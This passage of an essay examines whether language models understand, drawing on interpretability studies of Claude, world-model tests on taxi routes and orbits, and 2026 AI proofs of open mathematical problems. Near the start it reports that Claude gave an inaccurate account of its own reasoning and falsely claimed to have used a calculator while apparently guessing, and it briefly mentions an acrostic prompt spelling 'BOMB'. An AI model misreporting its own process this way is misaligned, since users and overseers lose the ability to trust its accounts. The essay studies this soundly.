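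Claude's explanation correctly proves that 36 + 59 is 95, but it misdescribes how Claude got the answer. The error shows that Claude didn't know how it had done this sum, not that it fails to understand addition. A person who has done thousands of sums might also see the answer at once and then recite the school method.

Claude's written reasoning can also match what it computed internally. When a problem required the square root of 0.64, tracing showed that Claude did take the root, as it said. But when asked for the cosine of 23,423, which it can't compute unaided, it claimed to have used a calculator, although it had none and seems to have guessed. In another test, the prompt asked Claude to join the first letters of four words and explain how to make what they spelled. Separate paths in the network produced the letters of "BOMB", and the researchers found that Claude had not combined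 them internally before it wrote the word.

Claude keeps track of its own limits in one respect. Its network contains features for being unable to answer, which are active by default. Other features switch them off when Claude recognises a name. Asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, Claude says basketball, but asked about an invented Michael Batkin, it says that it doesn't know. When the researchers artificially activated the features for a known answer, Claude made up a sport for Batkin. Similar errors also occur without interference. Claude credited the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy with a famous paper he didn't write, apparently because recognising his name was enough to weaken the "unable to answer" features. This is a rudimentary form of the awareness that Linnemann and Michels look for in scientific understanding, since the mechanism tracks whether a name is familiar but not always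 whether Claude knows the fact it is asked for.

### A map of Manhattan that could not exist

The features in Claude and the board in Othello-GPT suggest that learning to predict text can produce real structure. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) found a case in which good predictions and a successful probe gave too favourable an impression of what a network had learned. They trained networks on directions between the start and end points of real taxi rides in Manhattan. Each example gave a starting point, a destination and a list of moves such as "north" or "east". One network learned from the shortest routes, another from the routes that were shortest after street lengths were varied to imitate traffic, and a third from random routes.

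Given new pairs of places, the networks produced valid routes at least 96 percent of the time. The first network found the shortest route 97 percent of the time. A linear probe could read the current intersection from each network with at least 91 percent accuracy.

Predicting legal moves can be a very easy test, though. In an imaginary game, players drop discs into seven columns, each with room for 1,000, until all the columns are full. A move is illegal only if its column is full, so a program that picks columns at random will nearly always make a legal move without keeping track of the board. To show that the program isn't keeping track, a tester has to look many moves ahead, to the point where a column fills up on one board but not on another.

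Vafa and colleagues built two measures on this idea. Compression tests whether a network treats the same situation in the same way. If two routes reach the same intersection and have the same destination, the network should allow exactly the same continuations after both. Distinction tests whether it can tell different situations apart. Let D be the set of continuations that are valid in one situation but not the other and that separate the two only at their last step. Then

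recall = (members of D that the network allows in the first situation but not the second) / (members of D)

A network counts as allowing a continuation if it gives each move in the continuation a probability above 1 percent. The last column of the table shows how often the networks still produced a valid route when the team forced detours by replacing about one move in ten with another legal move chosen at random.

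| Training routes | Compression | Distinction (recall) | Valid routes with detours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 10% | 20% | 8% |
| Shortest, with varied street lengths | 5% | 24% | 3% |
| Random | 50% | 100% | 100% |

The team also drew a street map from the third network's routes, adding a false street only when a route couldn't be drawn without one. The map contained streets running in impossible directions and flyovers across other streets. To check whether occasional errors could explain this, the team put random errors into correct routes at the same rate as the network made them. The map drawn from those routes was much closer to the real Manhattan.

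The network behind the impossible map was the one that coped with detours, though people often cite the map and the failure at detours together, as if one explained the other. Even when the team replaced half of this network's moves, 97 percent of its routes were valid. The two networks that failed had learned only from shortest routes, in which a driver is never off course. Compression is also a strict measure. It compares two situations that are really the same, and the network fails the whole comparison if it allows a single continuation in one and not the other. The results still show the limits of probes. In the networks that broke down at detours, a probe could read the current intersection more than nine times out of ten, yet those networks couldn't find a way from there to the destination.

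The same team gave language models puzzles about who sits where in a row of three seats. GPT-4 solved every puzzle when the clues fixed the seating. But when two different sets of clues allowed the same seatings, it usually gave different answers about which further clues were possible, and its compression score was 21 percent. The Othello network trained on random games did well on both measures, while one trained on championship games did badly on both. Training data therefore seem to strongly affect whether a network forms a coherent world model, and varied data may be better than expert data.

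### Orbits without Newton's law

In the seventeenth century, Johannes Kepler found that planets move in ellipses, which let astronomers predict their positions. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses with a law that also applies to falling apples and tides. The law gives the force between two bodies of masses m₁ and m₂ at a distance r as

F = G m₁m₂ / r²

where G is a constant. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, asked whether a network trained to predict orbits would get as far as Newton. They trained it on ten million simulated solar systems, and it predicted the planets' positions almost perfectly.

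In their test, the inductive bias probe, the team gives the network a little data from a new task and looks at how it fills in the rest, without reading its activations. A network that had learned Newtonian mechanics should treat two planets alike when their positions, velocities and masses are alike. This network often gave different answers for similar planets and similar answers for different ones. In a more direct test, the team trained it further on 1 percent of the true forces on the planets of our solar system, and it predicted the other forces poorly.

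The team then trained the model to predict the strength of the force in thousands of other systems, and had a program search for a formula that fitted its predictions. The program found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems. One made the force proportional to cos(cos(2.19 m₁)), which leaves out both the distance and the second mass. A comparison method that received the true positions, velocities and masses led to Newton's law every time.

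Vafa and colleagues also applied the method to Othello. When they trained networks further to reconstruct the board, the networks often got some squares wrong but recovered "enough of" the board, in the researchers' words, to get the set of legal moves right. This needn't conflict with the experiments on Othello-GPT, which showed that the network uses its representation of the board to predict moves. A network can use a representation for the task it was trained on but not for a new one.

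Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, trace the trouble with orbits partly to the format of the data. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and given each interval its own token, so at the start of training neighbouring intervals were as unrelated as any two words. Liu and colleagues found that the trained network had learned only roughly which positions were close together, so that a circular orbit came out as a fuzzy cloud. Without accurate distances, a network can't compute a force that depends on distance.

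They then trained new networks on ordinary coordinates, adding a little random noise so the networks learned to correct small errors. They also varied how many past positions a network could use. The table shows how well linear probes could read two kinds of information, where 1 is a perfect reading.

| Positions available | Forces | Shape of the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | about 0.9 | 0.998 |
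| 2 | 0.999 | about 0.9 |

The networks seem to have fitted an ellipse, like Kepler, when given a long history of positions, and to have computed forces, like Newton, when given only two. This result is useful, but it doesn't show that a network will discover Newton's law without such a restriction. Two positions give a planet's location and velocity, which are enough to predict its next position with Newton's law, so the restriction builds in part of the answer. Every simulated system also had a sun of the same mass, so the networks never had to learn how the force depends on the sun's mass. The evidence comes from probes, and no interventions tested whether the networks used the forces.

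The networks given more positions also predicted orbits more accurately. If fitting ellipses is the better way to predict, training a network only to predict does not favor learning about forces. But someone who knew only the ellipses couldn't say what would happen if the sun suddenly lost half its mass. The dependence sense of understanding requires answers to questions like that, so in this sense a network could predict every orbit in its training data and still not understand why the planets move as they do.

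### Three tiers of understanding

Beckmann and Queloz propose a way to reconcile the positive and negative findings. They treat understanding as grasping connections, and distinguish three tiers of it based on what a network connects.

| Tier | What the network needs | Evidence | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conceptual | One feature that unites different descriptions of a thing | The feature responds to all of them, is strongest only for that thing, and changes the output when researchers change it | The Golden Gate Bridge in Claude 3 Sonnet |
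| State of the world | Links between features that match the facts, or a representation that follows changes | Probes can read the facts, and editing them changes the output to match | The board in Othello-GPT |
| Principled | A compact circuit that replaces many memorised cases with one rule | The circuit handles new cases, and switching parts off shows that it does the work | Rotations in modular addition |

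They conclude that language models can reach all three tiers, but that a model is a "motley mix" of mechanisms, from memorised passages and shallow shortcuts to circuits that embody a principle. Many of these run at once, and little in the network ensures that the best one determines the output. In one study they cite, researchers removed the weights that matter for only a few inputs. The model became worse at reciting text and answering factual questions from memory, but largely kept its ability to reason logically. Memory and reasoning therefore seem to rely on partly different weights.

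This picture explains how a model can do well at one task and fail at a closely related one. It also means that finding a good circuit in a model isn't enough reason to trust it, because a worse mechanism may determine the answer to the next question. People rely on shortcuts too, but Beckmann and Queloz think people are better at overriding them and at looking for a few principles that explain many facts.

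One objection to their account is that representing something may not amount to understanding it. A computer model of the climate contains jet streams, in the sense that an expert can find them in its simulated winds, but nobody would say that it understands them. Perhaps Othello-GPT contains a board only in this sense. Beckmann and Queloz reply that a simple linear probe can read the board, that the network's representations of neighbouring squares are themselves close together, and that editing the board changes the predicted moves.

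Their second point is the weakest, since Li and colleagues found traces of the same layout with an untrained network. The editing experiments are much stronger evidence, but they don't fully answer the objection, because changing the winds that make up a simulated jet stream would also change the climate model's forecast. Othello-GPT differs from the climate model in that it formed its representation without anyone programming the rules, and it uses the board to work out what may happen next. Someone who defines understanding as a grasp of how things depend on one another has reason to count that as understanding within the game, though someone who means conscious comprehension does not.

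The modular addition network is open to a different objection. It gives the right answer to every sum with a modulus of 113, but its weights are fixed, so it would not work with a modulus of 114. A person who understood the principle could change the modulus at once. Grimm requires that one be able to set a variable to a new value and work out the consequences. The network can do this for the two numbers it adds, but not for the modulus.

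Beckmann and Queloz would call this crystallised understanding, a grasp of a principle that training has fixed. They contrast it with fluid understanding, the ability to find a new principle during use. They doubted that language models had much fluid understanding, partly because of weak results on the ARC puzzles. The best models have since solved nearly all of those puzzles, and in the ARC games they wrote down rules and tested them as they played. The circuits that add 36 and 59 in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model from 2024, can't show how a newer network finds an unfamiliar rule.

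## Proofs of open mathematical problems

A mathematical problem that has stayed open for decades is an unusually good test of whether models only retrieve answers, because the training data may contain useful ideas and failed attempts but no solution to copy. Language models solved many such problems in 2026. The unit distance problem is a good one to examine closely because nine mathematicians published a detailed account of the solution and their opinions of it.

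### Points one unit apart

In 1946 the mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Points spaced one unit apart in a line give n − 1 pairs. A square grid with the same spacing gives about 2n, because most points have four nearest neighbours and each pair contains two points.

Shrinking the grid gives more. If the spacing is 1, a point far from the edges has 12 others at distance 5. Four of them lie along its row or column, and the other eight are three steps away in one direction and four in the other, since 3² + 4² = 5². Shrink the grid to a fifth of its size, and those 12 points are one unit away, which makes nearly 6n pairs. The distance √1105 is better still, with 32 points, because 1105 is a sum of two squares in several ways. By choosing better distances as the grid grew, Erdős got at least

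n^(1 + C / log log n)

pairs, where C is a constant. Since log log n grows without limit, though very slowly, the exponent sinks towards 1. Erdős conjectured that the same is true of every arrangement, so that nothing does much better than the grid. He eventually offered $500 for a proof or a disproof. The best upper limit, which dates from 1984, is about n^(4/3).

OpenAI (2026) announced in May that one of its internal models had disproved the conjecture. There are arrangements of n points with at least n^(1 + δ) pairs for infinitely many values of n, where δ is a fixed number above zero. The model's proof gave no value for δ, but the Princeton mathematician Will Sawin soon showed that 0.014 works. With that value, multiplying the number of points by a million raises the guaranteed number of neighbours per point by about 21 percent, whatever the starting number. On Erdős's grid, the gain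 from the same increase shrinks towards zero as the starting number grows.

According to OpenAI, this was a general-purpose reasoning model that had not been trained specifically for mathematics. The company gave it the problem as part of a collection of Erdős's problems.

### How the proof works

The grid points can stand for the numbers a + bi, where a and b are whole numbers and i is the square root of −1. These are the whole numbers of a simple number field, a system in which one can add, subtract, multiply and divide. In number fields of higher degree, each number takes more ordinary fractions to specify. Alon, Bloom and colleagues (2026) explain in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* that Erdős in effect kept the field fixed and used more and more primes, whereas the model kept the primes fixed and used fields of higher and higher degree.

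The whole numbers of such a field form a lattice in a space with many dimensions. The proof projects the lattice points inside a bounded region onto a plane. It also requires many numbers in the field that have size 1 in every coordinate. Two lattice points that differ by one of these numbers land exactly one unit apart in the plane.

Suppose f measures the degree, and the construction has at most Aᶠ points and at least Bᶠ unit distances, with B larger than A. The exponent is then at least

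log(Bᶠ) / log(Aᶠ) = log B / log A

which is above 1 and doesn't depend on f. With the invented values A = 100 and B = 110, it is about 1.02. So the exponent stays put as the number of points grows, and the conjecture is false.

Both main ingredients came from earlier work in algebraic number theory. To find enough special numbers, the proof combines primes in many ways, sorts the results into a limited number of classes, and compares those that share a class. Jordan Ellenberg and Akshay Venkatesh had used a similar argument for another purpose. The proof also needs fields whose lattices don't become too sparse as the degree rises, and a theorem of Evgeny Golod and Igor Shafarevich supplies an infinite tower of them. Other mathematicians had already used such towers to build error-correcting codes and to pack spheres in many dimensions. The new step was to let the degree grow in a problem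 about points in the plane.

### Why people had missed it

Sawin points out that replacing Erdős's number field with another fixed one gives the same bound, so there is no obvious reason to try a whole sequence of fields. Jacob Tsimerman, another of the nine, had once looked for a counterexample using fields of limited degree. He had thought of letting the degree increase but found the prospect "very scary", because it is hard to keep one's intuition when so many quantities change together.

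Melanie Matchett Wood believes the nine of them would have found the counterexample if they had spent as long looking for one as they did studying the model's solution. But most experts thought the conjecture was true, so nobody had a reason to assemble such a group. Thomas Bloom similarly argues that a person would have had to work seriously on the problem, try to disprove the conjecture, persist with other number fields, and know the right part of number theory. The model did all of this, and Bloom attributes its success to great patience and wide technical knowledge.

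The solution was not easy. A columnist for the Mathematical Association of America wrote that a graduate student who had done the same would now be a celebrity. Timothy Gowers, a Fields Medalist, wrote that he would have recommended the paper without hesitation to the *Annals of Mathematics*, one of the field's leading journals.

Gowers also suggests a way to measure how hard a proof is to find. Imagine giving an expert hints, written as efficiently as possible in k bits, and let t be the time the expert then needs to reconstruct the proof. The difficulty is roughly the lowest possible value of

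2ᵏ + t

because each extra bit doubles the number of hints that someone without help would have to try. For the unit distance problem, he thinks a few hints would take an expert a long way: look for a counterexample, generalise Erdős's grid, and try fields of increasing degree while keeping the primes small. He guesses that the proof of a closely related theorem, which Larry Guth and Nets Katz found by bringing surprising new tools into the subject, would need many more. Nobody has calculated either figure, and a hint always looks shorter once one knows the answer.

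### What the published reasoning shows

OpenAI published the chain of thought for this proof only as the summary that two experts had rewritten. Alon and colleagues quote and discuss the model's reasoning, but don't say which version they read. One quoted passage suggests that the best arrangements may need numbers of enormous degree, and describes this as "not just an annoyance but a source of possible counterexamples". That is close to the central idea of the proof. Arul Shankar reports that the model moved quickly through a wide range of ideas until it reached the crucial one, then worked it out methodically.

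If the experts added no ideas of their own, the text shows that the model considered the right idea and rejected many others. Because the text was rewritten, it can't show how orderly the original was. Even the raw text wouldn't show that the written steps produced the proof, a problem with every chain of thought. Gowers himself says that much of the "actual thought" may go on behind each written step. OpenAI could test whether the model relied on the written steps by deleting or altering the crucial passage and seeing whether it still found the proof.

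Shankar also noticed that the model spent most of its effort looking for a counterexample, although the prevailing belief was that none existed. He suggests that it may have had good intuition, a willingness to try long shots, or a tendency to attempt constructions. The last would be less impressive, because a model that always tries to build a counterexample will be right whenever one exists, much as a model that always looks for a trick does well on real riddles.

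The proof is better evidence than the model's account of how it found it. The mathematicians checked the proof, found it correct and simplified it. The model had controlled many primes where one is enough and used a slightly more awkward kind of tower than it needed. A person's first proof of a hard theorem often has similar flaws.

One success doesn't show how reliable the model is. Wood warns that the result leaves out all the times an AI has claimed a proof and been wrong, and Daniel Litt notes that the best results have come from running models through whole lists of problems and keeping the ones they solve. These failures matter when deciding whether to trust the next proof, but they matter much less to the claim that models only retrieve, because a single correct solution that no one had written down refutes the simplest version of that claim.

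### A strange code

On 6 October OpenAI released 372 more results, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. This concerns puzzles in which every item gets one of several colours, and each rule links two items so that the colour of one determines the colour of the other. If all the rules can hold at once, finding a solution is easy, because one can choose a colour for one item and follow the rules from there. Subhash Khot conjectured that the puzzle becomes extremely hard when only almost all of the rules can hold. It is then NP-hard even to tell such a puzzle from one in which hardly any rules can hold together. (NP-hard problems are at least as hard as a large family of problems for which nobody knows a fast method.)

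In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) published the first reactions of his wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked towards a proof for years. Proofs in this area often encode information as a long string of bits that a checker can test by reading only a few of them. Moshkovitz wrote that the proof "invents a completely new bizarre code", built by a "crazy recursive construction" and unlike the codes that specialists normally use.

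She was much less impressed by the writing. The paper mentioned earlier work without explaining how that work could be used despite known impossibility results. She found the paper impossible to read without AI. When she asked OpenAI's Astra for a reasonable statement of what the new code's test guarantees, it assembled one from claims scattered across the paper.

Lean, a program that checks every step of a formal proof, had accepted the proof. But Aaronson wrote the day after the release that humans had apparently understood almost none of the new proofs. Moshkovitz's judgement that the code is new therefore comes from an early reading, though she knows which codes others had tried.

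### Understanding, recombination or a black box

A mathematician who solved a famous problem would get credit for understanding it, and one can argue that a model that solves one deserves the same credit. Shankar concludes from the unit distance proof that current models can have "original ingenious ideas" and carry them out. The proof required working out how the number of unit distances changes when the degree rises and the primes stay the same. Correctly answering such a very demanding "what if" question is the sort of ability that philosophers such as Grimm have in mind when they write about understanding.

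When a person finds a proof, we infer more about their abilities than the proof itself shows. Someone who found this one could almost certainly explain why simpler attempts fail, adapt the argument and notice when it no longer applies. As Mancoridis and colleagues argue about exams, such inferences are safe only for solvers whose abilities are linked in the way human abilities are. We can't assume this of the model, but if it understands its proof, it should pass further tests about it.

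Sawin's remarks suggest a test of understanding. He considered whether the method extends to the related question of how few different distances n points can have. For that question, each prime improves the count by a factor only slightly above 1, which is too little to outweigh the losses from using a larger field. A solver who understood the proof should be able to find this obstacle and explain why it didn't arise in the original problem. The test would work best on the original model, since later models may have been trained on Sawin's answer.

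Subbarao Kambhampati called these "wondrous times" when Quanta Magazine asked him about the unit distance proof, but he doesn't think the model reasoned its way to it as a person would. His hypothesis is that models do approximate retrieval. A model that has practised on enough checkable problems can put together a plausible result, which someone or something then verifies. In *Mathematics and AI*, the computer scientist Goldberg (2026) likewise says a key ingredient is that the models have taken in all past mathematics, which no human can do.

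This explanation fits the unit distance proof well, since the proof's main ingredients were already in the literature. It predicts that models will succeed where the parts of a proof already exist and fail where a problem needs a major new idea. Gowers expected much the same in May. He at first thought the model had proved Erdős's conjecture, and he spent an evening wondering whether mathematicians would soon be finished. He was relieved to learn that it had found a counterexample, because he could imagine a computer doing that by trying many things and getting lucky.

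The pattern still held in August, when Gowers (2026) observed in *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?* that almost all the most famous problems models had solved had been solved with counterexamples. He also warned that it is not always clear what counts as a counterexample. For example, Ivan Vinogradov proved that every sufficiently large odd number is the sum of three primes. Logically, this refutes the claim that no number is large enough, but nobody would call the theorem a counterexample.

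By November the pattern had broken. The mathematician Levent Alpöge had used Anthropic's models to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. The ironically titled *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (Aaronson, 2026) reports that the proof runs to 17.4 million lines of Lean. Four days later OpenAI proved that the number of steps needed to multiply two n × n matrices grows essentially as n^(9/4), and that no method can achieve slower growth. Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, was most surprised by the proof of this limit. Such a proof has to rule out every possible method, including those nobody has thought of, and building a clever example doesn't do that.

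A defender of the recombination view can reply that these proofs may also consist of known pieces, joined in longer chains. This may be true, but human proofs build on known pieces too, and if every new proof counts as recombination, the explanation no longer predicts any failure. Aaronson (2026), in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, complains of a "neverending shell game" in which people deny that AI can do something and, once it has, say that no one ever doubted it. To avoid this, a sceptic would have to say in advance what a model that only recombines could not prove.

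The other half of Kambhampati's explanation has held up better. All these successes are in fields where a program or an expert can check the answer. If training on checked answers is the main source of the ability, models should be much weaker at mathematical work that no program can check, such as deciding which definitions are worth making. Gowers guessed in May that AI would soon be good at such work too.

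Melanie Mitchell commits to neither account, and she worries that a model may be right for the wrong reasons. She compares reasoning models with AlphaFold, Google's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, which relies on statistical associations so complex that nobody knows what they are. It works anyway, and biologists use it. On this view, a proof shows that the model works in mathematics but tells us little about how. The comparison predicts very little and gives no assurance that a model that can prove theorems will also be sound elsewhere.

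Unlike a predicted protein, a proof contains the reasons why its conclusion is true. If the proof is correct, those are good reasons to believe the theorem. We may still be wrong about how the model arrived at them, as Claude's account of carrying the one was wrong about how it added. How the model reached its answer matters most when it gives no proof.

Gowers's own research gives some reason to expect that language models prove theorems differently from people. His group in Cambridge tried to make computers prove interesting theorems by studying how people do it. Gowers (2026) admits in *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter* that language models now prove such theorems without any of the group's insights. That doesn't show that the models lack understanding, unless understanding has to work as ours does.

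### New results, methods and concepts

Besides settling a question, a proof may introduce a method that works on other problems, or a concept that changes how people think about a whole subject. The more a proof contributes beyond its result, the harder it is to explain as the product of a lucky search.

The unit distance proof clearly gave mathematicians a new result. Bloom asks whether they now understand discrete geometry better and answers with "a moderated yes". The proof showed that deep number theory is much more relevant to such questions than anyone suspected, and its main novelty was to apply known theory in an unexpected place. It introduced no powerful new geometric tools, whereas a proof of the conjecture probably would have.

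Later in May, *The sum-product conjecture is false for real numbers* (Bloom, Sawin and colleagues, 2026) refuted another well-known conjecture, and it cites the unit distance work. If the same idea helped there, the model had found something close to a method, although it was people who saw where else to apply it.

The Unique Games proof may have gone further. Its new kind of code is a tool that others could use, and it may also become a new concept, depending on what mathematicians find once they have understood it. Moshkovitz expected to learn a lot "from the aliens", but she still suspected that there might be a proof using a more natural code, in which case the strange one could turn out to be unnecessary.

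It isn't obvious who should get the credit for such ideas. In *Happy, those able to know the causes of things*, the mathematician Guillen (2026) argues that mathematicians should take shared pride in a novel idea in a model's output. Even if they should, what the model understood remains an open question. A student's best idea also owes a great deal to other people's books, and we don't usually take that as evidence that the student didn't understand them.

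### Solving problems as a proxy

In *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, Tao (2026) published a declaration on 11 September by 25 Fields medallists, including himself. They accepted that language models can solve major open problems, but objected to companies using such problems as a benchmark. They wrote that solving them is "only a tool and proxy" for the real goal of conceptual understanding. A famous problem used to be a landmark because its solution was a sure sign of new insight, which other mathematicians would spend years discussing and simplifying until students could learn it from a textbook. The medallists fear that a flood of hurried solutions will disrupt this process.

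They were writing about whether *people* will go on understanding mathematics, and did not claim that the models fail to understand their own proofs. But their argument bears indirectly on that claim. If solving a famous problem was a sign of insight because of how human mathematicians work, it may be a less reliable sign when a machine solves the problem.

Gowers, who did not sign, thinks that some mathematicians mainly want to solve problems and value understanding as a means, while others mainly want to understand and value solving problems as a means, and that neither attitude is wrong. Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind, in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026), adds that mathematicians routinely use theorems they haven't fully understood. The classification of finite simple groups, for example, takes up thousands of pages, more than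 one person can master, so by a strict standard no single person understands it. M. Levent Doğan, in the other response, agrees that understanding is the goal but asks why anyone should assume that AI will be good only at proving theorems.

Cohn (2026) argues in *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics* that the difference matters in practice because people who lack understanding can't work out what they need to know. They therefore ask the wrong questions, and a correct answer to the wrong question is of little use. In the cases from May and October, the models answered questions that people had posed long before. If a model regularly posed new questions that mathematicians found worth years of work, that would be a kind of evidence of understanding that solving existing problems can't provide.
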